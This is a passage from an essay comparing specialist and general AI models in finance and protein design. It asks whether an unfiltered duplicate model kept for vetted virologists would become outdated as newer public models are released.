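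BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than open models of a similar size, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg announced its model. Later that year, Li and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT scored slightly higher, about 61 to 57, at picking out names of people and organisations in financial agreements.

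The obvious explanation is the difference in training compute. By the usual rule of thumb for pretraining, BloombergGPT took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, more than a hundred times as much. A company building a model for one industry can rarely justify spending as much as a company that sells to a general market.

The kind of task also mattered. To answer a question about a company's margins, a model has to read a table, identify the relevant figures and do arithmetic over several steps. These are general skills, which a larger model trained on every subject learns better. Picking out names according to a particular convention depends more on familiarity with the documents, which may be why the specialist remained competitive on that task.

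About four-fifths of Bloomberg's financial text came from the web, and a general developer could have collected much of the same material. BloombergGPT therefore had relatively little knowledge that its competitor could not also have learned.

### Protein models have lasted longer

Specialist models have done better with proteins. In May 2026 Mark Zuckerberg's Biohub released a set of them, described in Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026), and a map of 6.8 billion proteins and 1.1 billion predicted structures. According to Biohub, the central language model, ESMC, trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. A second model, ESMFold2, turns ESMC's output into three-dimensional structures. Biohub's researchers used it in a computer search that took days to design binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) for five targets in cancer and immunology.

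Protein sequences aren't ordinary writing, and protein structures are sets of positions in space, so training on text helps a general model less here than it did in finance. The advantage this gives specialist models now looks smaller. In November, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, a study in which its general models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the results with those of RFdiffusion, a specialist design model from 2023.

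In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five target proteins. Specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, including at least one for each target. RFdiffusion's original paper reported 19% for five targets, only some of which were the same. OpenAI notes that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen designs before testing and on what they count as binding.

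The second experiment asked for less. GPT-6.2 rewrote parts of proteins that already worked, and the laboratory checked whether they still did:

| Task | Designs tested | Still bound to the target |
|---|---|---|
| New binders for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New sequences for fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

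OpenAI's newest internal model outperformed RFdiffusion, a specialist protein-design model, on MotifBench, a computer test that asks for a protein built around a specified feature. The internal model met the requirements for both the feature and the overall shape in 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 had scored slightly below RFdiffusion. No laboratory has confirmed the internal model's designs yet, and general models still trail specialists at predicting complete protein structures.

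General models have entered this field but have not replaced the specialist tools. One advantage they have over RFdiffusion is that a scientist can describe constraints in ordinary language, such as how many helices a protein should have or which amino acid it should bury on binding. 凤凰网 notes that a drug company might eventually prefer one general subscription to several specialist products. For now, the sensible arrangement seems to be the one OpenAI used in its first experiment, in which a general model directed the work and specialist models did the parts they are best at.

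A developer could also use the same arrangement to serve vetted users. It could keep some withheld knowledge in a small restricted tool, such as a protein model trained on viruses, and let its public flagship call that tool for approved virologists. The flagship would do the reasoning, so the tool would not need to match frontier models at it. OpenAI already offers a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 biological databases and tools. A restricted tool would work for sequences and structures, but not for the broad understanding of a field that comes from reading its literature.

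### Would a duplicate run age like BloombergGPT?

The unfiltered model would get the public model's full training compute and nearly all of the same data. It would therefore avoid the mistake that hurt BloombergGPT most, which was to devote about half of a much smaller training budget to finance.

The duplicate would start to fall behind after release if the developer did not replace it. If frontier training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three a year, the effective compute of new flagships would grow 12- to 15-fold a year. The duplicate would then have a hundredth of a new flagship's effective compute in a little under two years, which is about the gap between BloombergGPT and GPT-4. If training compute stopped growing and only the algorithms improved, the gap would take about four years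 to get that large.

Those estimates are crude, since growth rates may have changed and a hundredfold gap in compute may not have the same effect on a modern model. They also apply to general ability, where the duplicate has no special advantage. Its lead in the withheld subject should last longer than BloombergGPT's did in finance, because GPT-4 was trained on plenty of financial news, whereas a filtered public model would be trained on very little hazardous virology. How much longer depends on whether later public models can reconstruct that material or find it in documents.

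Rosalind and the cyber variants suggest an easier way to keep a specialist from becoming outdated, which is to retrain it from each new flagship. OpenAI can do this in weeks because the flagship's training, the expensive part, is already finished. If OpenAI filtered its flagships' training data, the same schedule would leave time to train a copy of each flagship briefly on the withheld text, provided that brief training is enough to restore the missing knowledge for vetted users.
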